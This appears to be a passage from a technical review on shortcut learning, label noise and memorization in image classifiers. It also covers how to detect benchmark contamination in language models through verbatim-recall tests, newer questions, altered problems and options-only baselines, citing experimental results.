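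That guarantee disappears in larger models. In the small example, every training point has an output of exactly 1, so the margins are already equal, yet the large shortcut still dominates. Puli and colleagues note that large models have many equal-margin solutions and that something else must select among them. Lim and colleagues likewise argue that an imbalance can persist under margin control. Still, all four losses that Puli and colleagues tested beat standard training on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. With models selected by class-balanced accuracy and no group labels, spectral decoupling scored 78.7% on Waterbirds and 70.3% on CelebA, against 69.1% and 57.5% for standard training.

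The remedy of You and colleagues follows from their claim about neurons. They copy the network, set the 0.01% of neurons with the largest weights or gradients to zero in the copy, and train the original to produce features similar to the copy's while still predicting the labels. The gain on Waterbirds was large but sensitive to the settings. Fine-tuning for 10 passes through the data instead of 20 gave 55.0%, worse than the 64.0% from standard training, and starting 10 passes earlier gave 65.9%. The fine-tuning may also help for reasons unrelated to memorization, because it adds a loss that compares altered copies of each image.

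Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use a memorization signal to choose which examples to keep. An example's average loss over training approximates its memorization score with little compute. They show that a single such score is misleading when there is a shortcut, because early in training minority examples have a high loss and majority examples a low one, however easy or hard the bird is to recognize. So they compute two scores, one from a model trained to rely on the shortcut and the other from a second model trained with the first one's predictions added to its outputs, much as in memorization-aware training.

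The method first selects examples with a high score on the shortcut model, which are probably exceptions. It fills the remaining places with majority examples that range from easy to hard on the second model. On Waterbirds, an ordinary class-balanced model trained on the selected 10% of the data had a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for the same kind of model trained on all the data. A random 10% gave 62.2%, so the choice of examples matters. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% with all the data to 92.8% with the selected 10%. The method used no group labels.

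Selecting 10% of the training set is convenient on Waterbirds because its roughly 240 minority images would make up half of the 480 selected if Fazla and Hashemi's method found them all. A random subset balanced with true group labels did slightly better than the method on Waterbirds, at 92.7%, and about equally well on a dataset of cars in urban and rural scenes. On two other image datasets, the method beat the balanced subset by 9 and 12 points, though the balanced subset's results on one of them varied widely between runs.

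The comparison also includes the simpler approach of keeping the examples with the largest errors early in training. This gave 88.1% on Waterbirds, but only 28.5% on the car images, where ordinary training on all the data gave 66.0%. A developer who selects examples by a single difficulty score therefore needs to check the result on each new dataset.

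## Cases that fit more than one diagnosis

Most of the methods in the last section find minority examples by looking for training examples that a network gets wrong or learns late. Mislabeled examples show the same signs, so a developer can easily mistake one problem for the other. Similar confusion arises when label errors follow a pattern, when a cue matches the label only by chance, and when wrong labels make a shortcut worse.

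### Minority examples and mislabeled examples

Suppose the Waterbirds training set contains a gull in a forest and a sparrow in a forest, both labeled "waterbird". The gull's label is right and the sparrow's is wrong. A network that relies on the background predicts "landbird" for both, so both have a high loss, are fitted late, and get high memorization scores. Both images also belong to the same recorded group, waterbirds on land, so the only way to tell them apart is to look at the bird itself.

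George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* that an odd label stands out as an error when a dataset has many similar examples. When there are only a few and their labels disagree, the data alone can't show whether an odd label is a mistake or a rare but correct case. George and colleagues expect detection methods to fail in such sparse regions without further assumptions, and minority groups are usually found there.

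Many methods for noisy labels treat low-loss examples as more trustworthy and rely less on the rest, while many methods for shortcuts give high-loss examples extra weight.

#### What upweighting errors does to wrong labels

Just Train Twice belongs to the second kind. It upweights the examples a first model gets wrong by adding many copies of them to the training data for a second model. This works only if most of this "error set" consists of minority examples.

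A count for Waterbirds shows how quickly that can change. Suppose the first model uses only the background, and a given share of all labels is wrong at random. The model then misclassifies the correctly labeled minority images and the mislabeled majority images:

| Wrong labels | Minority images in the error set | Mislabeled majority images in the error set | Share of the error set with wrong labels |
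|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 238 | 46 | 16% |
| 5% | 228 | 228 | 50% |
| 10% | 216 | 456 | 68% |
| 30% | 168 | 1,367 | 89% |

Wrong labels outnumber minority images when the noise rate exceeds the minority's share of the data, which is 5% here. Copying the error set can also make wrong labels outweigh right ones within the majority groups. With 10% noise, this happens once each error counts more than nine times as much as other examples, and with 30% noise, about 2.3 times as much. Beyond that threshold, a model can lower its loss by giving the wrong answer on ordinary images.

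Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, tested this by flipping training labels at random. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, did the same with newer methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent, with the first four rows from the 2022 experiments and the others from the 2026 ones:

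| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| SSA (estimates group labels, then uses group DRO) | 88.7 | 87.2 | 80.3 | 74.7 |
| END (upweights uncertain examples) | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| AFR (upweights high-loss examples, retrains the last layer) | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
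| KNN-RAD (corrects labels from similar examples, retrains the last layer) | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| POTER (upweights examples similar to known minority ones) | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

With 10% noise, Just Train Twice was already worse than standard training. With 30% noise, its average accuracy was 10.7%, far below guessing. A model that had learned the background rule in reverse would score about 5%, so the network probably learned something close to the reversed rule from the upweighted errors.

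Group DRO had group labels for every training image and still lost 38 points. This may be because wrong labels put images in the wrong groups. If the groups are based on the recorded labels, 10% noise puts about 350 mislabeled landbirds into the group "waterbirds on land" alongside 50 real waterbirds. Group DRO would then give the most weight to a group made up mostly of mislabeled images.

#### What noise filters do to rare examples

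A developer who assumes that high-loss examples are mislabeled will also delete rare examples whose labels are correct. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, measured how often this happens. They took a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes and removed images from some classes, so that the rarest class had a sixteenth as many images as the most common. They also replaced up to 40% of the labels in some classes, which made about 20% of all labels wrong. Because they made these changes themselves, they knew which images were mislabeled and which were correctly labeled but rare.

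| Filter | Share of wrong labels removed | Share of the rarest correct images kept |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 69% | 3% |
| Accuracy over the course of training | 88% | 0.3% |
| Margin over the course of training | 86% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy over training and distance to the class center | 46% | 61% |

The first three filters each cut the data at the median score, so they discarded about half of the images although only a fifth had wrong labels. A less aggressive cut would have kept more of the rarest images, but discarding half the data at random would still have kept about 50% of them, so these filters clearly removed rare images disproportionately. Models trained on the remaining data scored 24% to 26% on a balanced test set, compared with 35% for the model trained with the filter in the last row.

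That filter relies on how the network's inner features change during training. The features of correctly labeled images in a class move closer together, even when the images are hard to learn, while a mislabeled image tends to stay apart because it looks unlike the rest. Forouzesh and Thiran therefore measure each image's distance from the average features of its class when training accuracy reaches 50%. They combine this distance with the image's accuracy over training to sort the images into easy, hard and mislabeled clusters. Using this filter on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, they estimated that 10% of the labels were wrong, close to the known rate of about 9%.

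This may not work for minority examples under a shortcut, because the rare images in the experiment belonged to rare classes. If a network's features mostly describe the background, the features of a correctly labeled gull in a forest will be far from those of the average waterbird, and the image will look mislabeled.

#### Telling them apart

END, the method of Oh and colleagues, upweights examples on which the model is uncertain instead of those with high loss. Unlike loss, uncertainty does not depend on the recorded label. Suppose a model gives the mislabeled sparrow a 98% chance of being a landbird and the gull a 60% chance. The loss is 3.9 for the sparrow and 0.9 for the gull, so a method based on loss upweights the sparrow. Uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the prediction, is 0.10 for the sparrow and 0.67 for the gull, so END upweights the gull. In a simplified linear setting,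 Oh and colleagues prove that high-loss examples are more likely than average to be mislabeled, but the most uncertain examples are not.

The advantage disappears if the model is confident about the gull too. A network that relies on the background might give the gull a 95% chance of being a landbird, and its prediction would then look much like the one for the sparrow. To prevent this, END trains its first model with a loss that is less affected by wrong labels and a penalty on confident answers, and averages predictions over many versions of the weights. With 30% label noise on Waterbirds, up to 30% of the selected examples came from minority groups, compared with 5% of the whole training set, but most were still from majority groups.

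POTER, the method of Jo and colleagues, compares training images with a small set of minority examples whose labels and groups are known:

1. Represent every image by features from a pretrained network.
2. Within each recorded class, compute the cheapest way to move the weight of the training images onto the known minority images, where cost grows with the distance between features. This is called an optimal transport problem.
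3. Give each training image a score for how much the total cost would rise if the image had more weight.
4. Train once, giving images with low scores more weight.

The sparrow labeled "waterbird" is compared with real waterbirds on land. Its background matches theirs, but it gets little weight because it is a different kind of bird and its features are far from theirs. A gull on the open sea also gets little weight, because its background doesn't match. On the original Waterbirds dataset, the average weights were 6.3 and 10.2 in the two minority groups, and 0.3 and 1.9 in the majority groups.

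Jo and colleagues also put noise only into the minority groups, which is the hardest case for methods that rely on the training labels. As the noise rate in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy dropped by about 81 points on Waterbirds, to 7.5%, and by about 16 points on CelebA, to 63.7%. At 60% noise, POTER still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA. Once most labels in a group are wrong, a method that corrects each label from its neighbors will tend to change the right ones. This is hard to detect from the overall noise rate, because 60% of the Waterbirds minority is only 144 images, or 3% of the training set.

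POTER avoids the problem by relying on correctly labeled validation images from the minority groups. The Waterbirds validation set probably has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the 56 in the training set. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when a group is missing from the validation set.

Without such a set, a person has to look at the images. Checking a random 100 of the high-loss examples gives the share of wrong labels to within about 10 percentage points. Upweighting errors is reasonable if that share is small, but if it is large, it makes sense to correct the labels first. With 10% noise on Waterbirds, checking all 672 images in the error set and correcting their labels would fix 456 of the 480 wrong labels. The other 24 are minority images whose wrong label agrees with the background, so they have low loss and a check of high-loss examples would miss them.

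### Label errors that follow a pattern

A model can only memorize random labeling errors, but it can learn errors that follow a rule. George and colleagues say such errors can come from rules that experts write to label examples automatically, crowd workers who differ in how reliably they follow instructions, and search engines that supply labels for images collected from the web.

Suppose 10% of a collection's photographs show landbirds on water. One annotator calls every bird on water a waterbird, and the other annotators make no mistakes. Nothing in a photograph shows who labeled it. A model could judge every photograph by the bird, or it could copy the annotator's habit and call every bird on water a waterbird. Their accuracies, in percent, would be:

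| Share labeled by that annotator | Rule | Held-out test, recorded labels | Held-out test, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Judge by the bird | 97 | 100 |
| 30% | Copy the habit | 93 | 90 |
| 60% | Judge by the bird | 94 | 100 |
| 60% | Copy the habit | 96 | 90 |

When the annotator has labeled 60% of the photographs, a model scores higher on held-out data by copying the annotator's habit than by following the intended rule. The labels are wrong, so this is label noise. It is also shortcut learning, because the model follows a simple rule that passes the held-out test but fails where the intended rule succeeds. If the photographs contain some trace of the annotator, such as a file format, the model can apply the habit to that annotator's photographs alone and score 100% on the recorded labels, whatever share of the photographs the annotator labeled.

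The usual signs of noise fitting are missing. There is no generalization gap, and the memorization scores are low because leaving one photograph out still leaves many others with the same error. Deleting high-loss examples does harm, because in the 60% case those are the landbirds on water that other annotators labeled correctly. Shortcut remedies that define groups by the recorded labels don't help much either, because they count the mislabeled landbirds as ordinary waterbirds on water.

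To tell a patterned label error from other shortcuts, a developer can have new annotators relabel a random sample of held-out examples without seeing the old labels or the model's answers. If the model agrees with the old labels more often than with the new ones, it has learned the labelers' errors. If the dataset lists who labeled each example, the developer can also train on some annotators' labels and test on others'. The remedy is to correct the labels or the labeling rule.

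#### Co-occurring objects in ImageNet

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) found errors of this kind in ImageNet while looking for shortcuts. For each of the 1,000 classes, they picked the five most important features of a network whose features are relatively easy to interpret, and had people judge whether each feature showed the object itself or something else. They found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, then ranked the images in each of those classes by how strongly the spurious features appeared. For example, otters in water ranked above otters on land.

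All 89 models tested were less accurate on the images ranked lowest for the cues than on those ranked highest, as expected if they rely on the cues. But in 15.7% of the classes, the models did worse when the cue was present. The most striking example is "car wheel", where the cue is the body of a car. Accuracy was 54.2 percentage points lower on the images that showed the most car than on those that showed the least.

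This is partly a shortcut, because the body of a car is also the main evidence for several other classes, but the labels are also at fault. An image of a whole car labeled "car wheel" could just as well be labeled "sports car", yet a model that gives the second answer is marked wrong. Wang and colleagues checked the images against a later relabeling that records every class present. In the five classes where the cue hurt most, 80% of the highest-ranked images contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the lowest-ranked and 14% of validation images overall.

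Mistaking these images for minority examples can make retraining less effective. Wang and colleagues retrained the last layer of several networks on the 100 lowest-ranked images of each class. This narrowed the accuracy gap between high- and low-ranked images by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on the images the network had misclassified did not close the gap and lowered overall accuracy by more. A plausible reason is that many of the misclassified images had questionable labels.

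### Correlations that hold only by chance

In a small sample, some irrelevant features match the label by luck. Suppose a training set has 20 images in two equally common classes, and each image has 1,000 irrelevant features that are either present or absent at random. The chance that a given feature matches the label on at least 17 of the 20 images is about 0.13%, so on average one or two of the 1,000 will. A model that predicts from one of them gets at least 85% of the training images right and 50% of new ones.

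An image classifier may rely on a feature that correlates with the label only by chance in its training data. This is overfitting by the definition used so far, because the pattern does not hold on new examples. But the model behaves as though it had learned a shortcut, because its prediction changes when a developer edits the feature in an image. The edit alone can't show whether the correlation holds beyond the training data.

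A larger sample can help separate a chance correlation from a real one. With 100 images, the chance that any of 1,000 features unrelated to the label reaches 85% agreement with it is less than one in a million, while a cue that really agrees with the label 85% of the time will still do so. If a model is trained on a quarter, half and all of the data, its reliance on a chance correlation should fall as the data grow, while its reliance on a real one usually won't. A held-out test also separates the two, as long as its examples are independent of the training examples. If many images from the same 20 patients appear on both sides of the split, for example, leakage can make a chance correlation look real.

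A developer who mistakes a real correlation for a chance one will waste effort collecting more data from the same source. The opposite mistake leads to reweighting, which works poorly for a chance correlation in 20 images because the few exceptions would get large weights and the model could memorize them.

#### Memorized features unrelated to the label

A model can also tie an irrelevant feature to the label of a single example. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, study inputs made of a core part that determines the label and an independent, spurious part. After training, they keep the spurious part of a training example, replace the core part, and check whether the model still gives the original example's label. It can do so only if it has memorized the connection between the spurious part and that label.

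For models that are linear in their trained weights and fit every training example, they show that the output on the altered input is approximately

f(altered input) = f₋(altered input) + γ × [g − f₋(original input)].

f is the trained model, f₋ is the same model trained without this example, g is the example's label, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar the model's features make the two inputs. The first term contains no information about the label. The second is γ times f₋'s error on the example.

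Suppose the label is 1 and γ is 0.25. If the model would have output 0.9 without training on the example, the spurious part picks up 0.025 of the label. If it would have output −0.5, the spurious part picks up 0.375. Irrelevant features therefore become attached mainly to examples the model has to memorize, and the effect weakens as the model gets better at predicting new examples.

The value of γ depends on how much of the input is spurious and on the network's activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies. Bombari and Mondelli derive an exact formula for γ in a linear approximation to a two-layer network. If half of the input is spurious, γ is 0.25 for one activation function they tested and about 0.004 for another.

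They checked the theory by adding a frame of random noise around MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. After training, they blacked out the picture and tested the networks on the frame alone. The networks guessed the training label more often than chance. Their success rate fell as the training set grew, while accuracy on new images rose. The same pattern appeared in fully connected, convolutional and ResNet networks, which the theorems do not cover. Because the frames were independent of the labels, this is good evidence that the networks had memorized them, but it doesn't show what happens when a cue is correlated with the label.

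#### A cue in a handful of examples

Memorizing noise frames does little harm to new predictions because the frames never recur, but a logo or watermark can. Bombari and Mondelli cite evidence that networks pick up even rare cues, but they do not analyze such cues. The small linear model from earlier sections can show how a rare cue harms predictions when it recurs.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 photographs, each with its own feature of size 1 and a shared feature that shows the type of bird. Three landbirds are mislabeled "waterbird" and carry the same photographer's logo. The model fits every label with a weight of 0.97 on the bird-type feature and 1.48 on the logo. It classifies new landbirds correctly when they have no logo, but misclassifies those with the logo, giving an output of 0.51 in the direction of "waterbird". If the three photographs had no logo in common, the model would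 memorize each of them separately and classify new landbirds correctly.

Suppose a bird classifier learns from three coincidences in its training set that a logo means the bird is not a landbird, and is otherwise always right. If 3% of new photographs have the logo and half of those show landbirds, its held-out score is 98.5%, and few developers would investigate further. If a website then puts the same logo on every photograph, the model gets every landbird wrong. The model learned the cue by overfitting, but the cue acts like a shortcut on any input with the logo.

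A developer can test for a suspected rare cue by pasting it onto held-out images and counting how many predictions change. The remedy also differs from that for a common shortcut. Correcting three labels fixes the problem, and so does an ordinary penalty on large weights, which made things worse for the 20 minority examples in the earlier discussion of regularization. With λ = 3, the weight on the logo falls to 0.83 and the weight on the bird only to 0.93, so the prediction again depends mainly on the bird. However, a developer who chooses λ by held-out accuracy might miss this, because accuracy improves by at most 1.5 points.

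### Label noise that strengthens a shortcut

Wrong labels can also make a network rely more on a cue that has nothing to do with them. The argument builds on the previous section's idea that large models prefer the solution with the least to memorize. Suppose a training set has n examples, an intended feature that always gives the true label, and a cue that agrees with the true label in a share ρ of them. If a share η of the labels is then flipped at random:

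- A model that uses the intended feature must memorize the flipped examples, which number nη.
- A model that uses the cue must memorize the examples where the cue disagrees with the recorded label. These are the unflipped exceptions and the flipped majority examples, which number n[(1 − ρ)(1 − η) + ρη].

The difference is n(1 − ρ)(1 − 2η), which shrinks as the noise rate rises. With 1,000 examples and a cue that is right 90% of the time, the counts are:

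| Wrong labels | To memorize with the intended feature | To memorize with the cue | Saved by the intended feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| 25% | 250 | 300 | 50 |
| 40% | 400 | 420 | 20 |

The model must memorize noisy labels whichever feature it uses, so noise reduces the advantage of the intended feature. If the shortcut cue is easier to use, that smaller advantage may no longer be enough for the model to learn the intended feature instead.

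Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, turn this into a theorem about linear classifiers with more weights than examples. They compare a classifier that uses only the intended features with one that uses only the cue, where each also memorizes whatever its features get wrong. The classifier that uses the cue has the smaller weights overall, with high probability, if

(squared weights on the intended features) − (squared weights on the cue) ≥ n(1 − ρ)(1 − 2η)C,

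where C is the average cost of memorizing an example. Gradient descent favors small weights, so it would then tend towards the cue. A stronger cue and more noise both lower the right-hand side, while more data raise it.

The theorem alone doesn't settle the matter, because noise can also change the left-hand side. In the small linear model, noise spread evenly over the groups multiplies the weights on the intended feature and the cue by the same factor, 1 − 2η, so the balance between them stays the same. Experiments are needed to find out whether noise shifts the balance in other models.

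#### Evidence from simulations and real images

Qiao and Low trained a linear classifier on 1,000 synthetic examples, with a cue that was right 99% of the time and 3,000 irrelevant features it could use to memorize examples. With clean labels, it classified new minority examples almost perfectly. As they added label noise, its errors rose much faster in the minority group than in the majority group, and its decision boundary turned towards the cue. In this setting, the difference between the weights on the two kinds of feature changed little with noise, which supports their reading of the theorem. More training data reduced the errors in both groups.

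The researchers found a similar pattern on Colored MNIST, where color agreed with the label 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. Without added label noise, standard training did about as well as methods designed for shifted data. With label noise, its performance fell much faster than that of two of those methods, IRM and V-REx, which penalize a model for performing differently on different parts of the training data. For IRM, the researchers show that a strong penalty reverses the direction of training once the model becomes too confident about an example, which keeps it from fully fitting wrong labels.

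On photographs, these methods had no clear advantage. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which training gave equal weight to each of the four groups:

| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 10% noise | CelebA, no added noise | CelebA, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.7 | 61.4 | 88.1 | 63.1 |
| Group DRO | 84.9 | 61.9 | 87.6 | 63.0 |
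| IRM | 87.0 | 58.8 | 88.0 | 59.3 |
| V-REx | 87.4 | 59.2 | 89.3 | 60.2 |

Every method lost more than 20 points, which could mean that noise increases reliance on the shortcut or that it removes most of the benefit of balancing the groups. The experiments of Oh and colleagues suggest the second explanation. When they added 30% noise to standard training, which did not balance the groups, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by only 6 points, less than the 8-point fall in average accuracy. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy stayed at about 48%, while average accuracy fell by 9 points. Noise therefore didn't make the unbalanced networks noticeably more dependent on the shortcut.

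Qiao and Low suggest two reasons the effect may be weaker on real images. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, so they have less time to memorize noise, and the cue is not always the easier feature to learn. In CelebA, for example, gender may be harder to detect than blond hair.

A developer can test whether wrong labels are strengthening a shortcut in a particular model by flipping a further 5% and 10% of the training labels at random, retraining, and comparing majority and minority accuracy on a test set with checked labels. If both fall at a similar rate, noise is a separate problem from the shortcut. If minority accuracy falls much faster, correcting labels should reduce the model's reliance on the shortcut or restore the benefit of balancing.

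Correcting the labels won't remove the shortcut, since standard training relies on the background in Waterbirds even without added noise. But a developer who ignores the noise may see a network trained with balancing score about 60% on its worst group and conclude that balancing doesn't work on this data. They might then try a method that upweights errors, which would make the result worse with 10% noise. Checking the labels before changing the training objective is therefore safer.

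## Diagnosing language models and trained agents

A developer who splits a collection of bird photographs knows which ones the model trained on, but this is often impossible to know for language models. These models learn from huge amounts of web text, and companies that keep their models closed do not disclose which text they used. That text may include benchmarks, the public sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. This overlap, called contamination, has the same effect as leakage between a training set and a held-out test set, but nobody outside the company can search for the duplicates.

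*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for finding exact phrases in internet-scale text, lists several ways test questions get into training data. Some benchmarks take their questions from the web, some online quizzes reuse benchmark questions, and some blogs and papers quote them as examples. Most of the contaminated entries contained the answer as well as the question. An exact search misses altered copies. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, cites experiments in which masked or noisy versions of test questions raised scores almost as much as clean data from the same domain.

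Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, estimated the extent of contamination in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. By comparing wording, they judged 13.8% of 513 sampled questions to be contaminated, and they estimated that this raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the category. Estimates for single subjects are much less certain because the sample has only about nine questions per subject.

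A high score on a benchmark can therefore come from recall, from a shortcut in the format of the questions, or from the skill that the benchmark is meant to measure. One would expect these results:

| Source of the score | Questions written after training | Altered questions, same method | Answer options only | Completing a question from its first part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the test questions | low | low | high, if the model recalls the options | often word for word |
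| A cue in the answer options | high, if the new options have the same cue | high, if the cue survives | high | rarely word for word |
| The intended skill | high | high | chance or somewhat above | rarely word for word |

### Verbatim recall

The most direct test for contamination is to give a model the first part of a question and check whether it produces the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them. Llama3.1-8B, a general model of similar size, did so for 3.8%.

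Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the correct answer to the problem, which was 53.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. This second measure is harder to interpret because a model that has recalled the whole question can then work out the answer, as it does step by step in their published example. So the test shows that the model had seen the questions, but not that it had memorized the answers.

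Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, checked how often the test gives a wrong result by running it on seven open models, using MATH-500 and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, so none of the models could have memorized them. When prompted with 40% or 60% of an AIME problem, no model reproduced the rest exactly. With 80%, the models did so in 8.6% of cases, because many AIME problems end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which is then all that is left to predict.

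Looser scoring gave false alarms even with shorter prompts. Some researchers count a problem as recalled if the model's continuation overlaps the true text by at least 75% on a standard measure. With a 60% prompt, this rule flagged 2.1% of the AIME cases. On MATH-500, it flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left to complete, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25. Wu and colleagues' finding still holds because they required an exact match at 60%. Their 80% results are less reliable, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 problems from 80% prompts although it had never seen them.

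Anand recommends comparing each model with models from other families on the same problem. If they can also complete its text, the ending is probably predictable rather than memorized. This control cut the share of MATH-500 problems flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%, and at most 1.6% remained flagged for the five models outside its family.

A negative result is weak evidence that a model is clean. One of the models in the audit, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, yet it completed only 2.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when prompted with 60% of each problem. It may have lost the ability to recite the problems while still benefiting from having seen them, though Anand notes that his results do not prove this. Other detection methods use the probability a model assigns to each word of a test question. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*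 (2026) cites evaluations in which these signals were often too weak to separate text a model had seen from text it had not.

### Questions written after training ended

A model can't have memorized a question that did not exist when its training ended, so Wu and colleagues compared models on old and new questions. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems exactly and none of the AIME 2025 problems. It also completed none of the 100 problems in the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, a benchmark that its developers update with new questions. From the partial text of those 100 problems, it answered only 2% correctly, and Llama3.1-8B answered 1%.

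To find out how much recall adds to a score, a developer can compare the model's accuracy on complete questions from before and after its training ended. But exams vary in difficulty, and small ones give noisy scores. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so a model that solves half of them on average has a standard error of about 9 percentage points on each set and 13 on the difference, and a 20-point drop could easily be due to chance. Testing a control model whose training ended before both exams would show whether the newer one is harder. New questions may also resemble old ones, and Anand notes that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the competition.

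A program can generate unlimited new questions. Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions to investigate why training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, while the same training did little or nothing for Llama. On the generated arithmetic, only correct rewards steadily improved performance, so they concluded that the MATH-500 gains came from contamination rather than Qwen's stronger mathematical ability.

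That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because long arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics. Random rewards might help with one and not the other for reasons unrelated to recall. Wu and colleagues themselves found that much of the apparent gain came from the prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did badly on questions in the standard chat format, and training mostly restored the score it got without that format.

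### Altered questions

Researchers can also change a known question so that its old answer is wrong. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, asked 12 doctoral students to write two variants of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. One variant can be solved by the same method as the original, and the other needs a different and harder method. A second annotator checked each answer. The researchers tested 18 models, and these are some of the results, in percent correct:

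| Model | Original | Same method | Different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

These models are old, but the design is still useful. The same-method variants are the better test of recall, since a model that has the skill should do about equally well on them. MetaMath-13B did much worse, but only on problems from the published training set of MATH, where its accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3%. On problems from the test set, its accuracy rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. This is the ordinary generalization gap of a model that memorized its training examples.

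The result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is more surprising. Its base model could recite more than half of MATH-500, but when the numbers were changed in 115 problems from the MATH test set, the instruction-tuned model's accuracy fell only from 58.3% to 53.9%, or five problems. The comparison is rough because MATH-500 and the 115 problems are not the same set, but it suggests that a model can have seen a benchmark and still solve most of the questions by a method that works with new numbers.

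#### What a drop shows

The largest drops were on the different-method variants, which the annotators deliberately made harder. The 16.5-point drop that Huang and colleagues highlight for o1-mini is the difference between its scores on the two kinds of variant. It doesn't measure how much of the score came from memorization, because even a model that had never seen the originals would probably do worse on the harder variants.

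To separate the causes, the researchers read the models' wrong answers. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the probability that all three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the altered problem, the three give presentations in a set order, and the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. From 20 errors, the researchers estimated that this kind of mistake accounted for 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's. With so few errors, the true figure for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

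The model applies a method that works on the original question and on variants solved the same way, but it fails when a small change to the question makes that method wrong. By the definitions used here, this is closer to a shortcut, although Huang and colleagues call it a new form of memorization.

*MatheMagic* (2025) applies the same idea without anyone reading the errors. It changes the rules of arithmetic and counts how often a model's answer would be correct under the ordinary rules. Some models gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain, even with worked examples of the new rules in the prompt. If they had merely found the new rules difficult, they would have made many different mistakes.

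A drop in accuracy on an altered benchmark can also come from wrong reference answers. In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) checked three automatic methods for rewriting questions and found that only 80% to 87% of the rewritten MATH problems had correct reference answers. At the 80% rate, a model that solves 90% of the problems would lose about 18 points, which would look like memorization. Their own method keeps a rewritten problem only if an automated prover proves its answer and a proof checker accepts the proof.

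Some models scored lower on these verified problems than on the originals, and others scored higher. The method could rewrite only 59% of the MATH problems, probably the easier ones, since it rarely succeeded on harder benchmarks such as AIME. The verified problems are therefore a better test of recall than of how well models solve difficult problems.

An altered benchmark is most informative when the researchers have checked its answers and kept the method for solving each question the same. As with other shifted tests, a control helps, in this case a model that is unlikely to have seen the original questions.

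### Answer options without the question

Multiple-choice questions allow a version of the cue-only baseline in which the model sees the answer options but not the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) applied this test to 12 models, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Every model did well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. If each question has four options and the model guesses at random when it finds no clue, it must have found a usable clue in about 41% of the questions.

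A model that answers multiple-choice items without seeing the question may not be using a shortcut. Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC. In some, the models relied on superficial cues, such as choosing the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, or guessed the missing question and answered it. When a model guessed the question and then chose correctly, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. The traces are limited evidence because a model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. The researchers also could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training.

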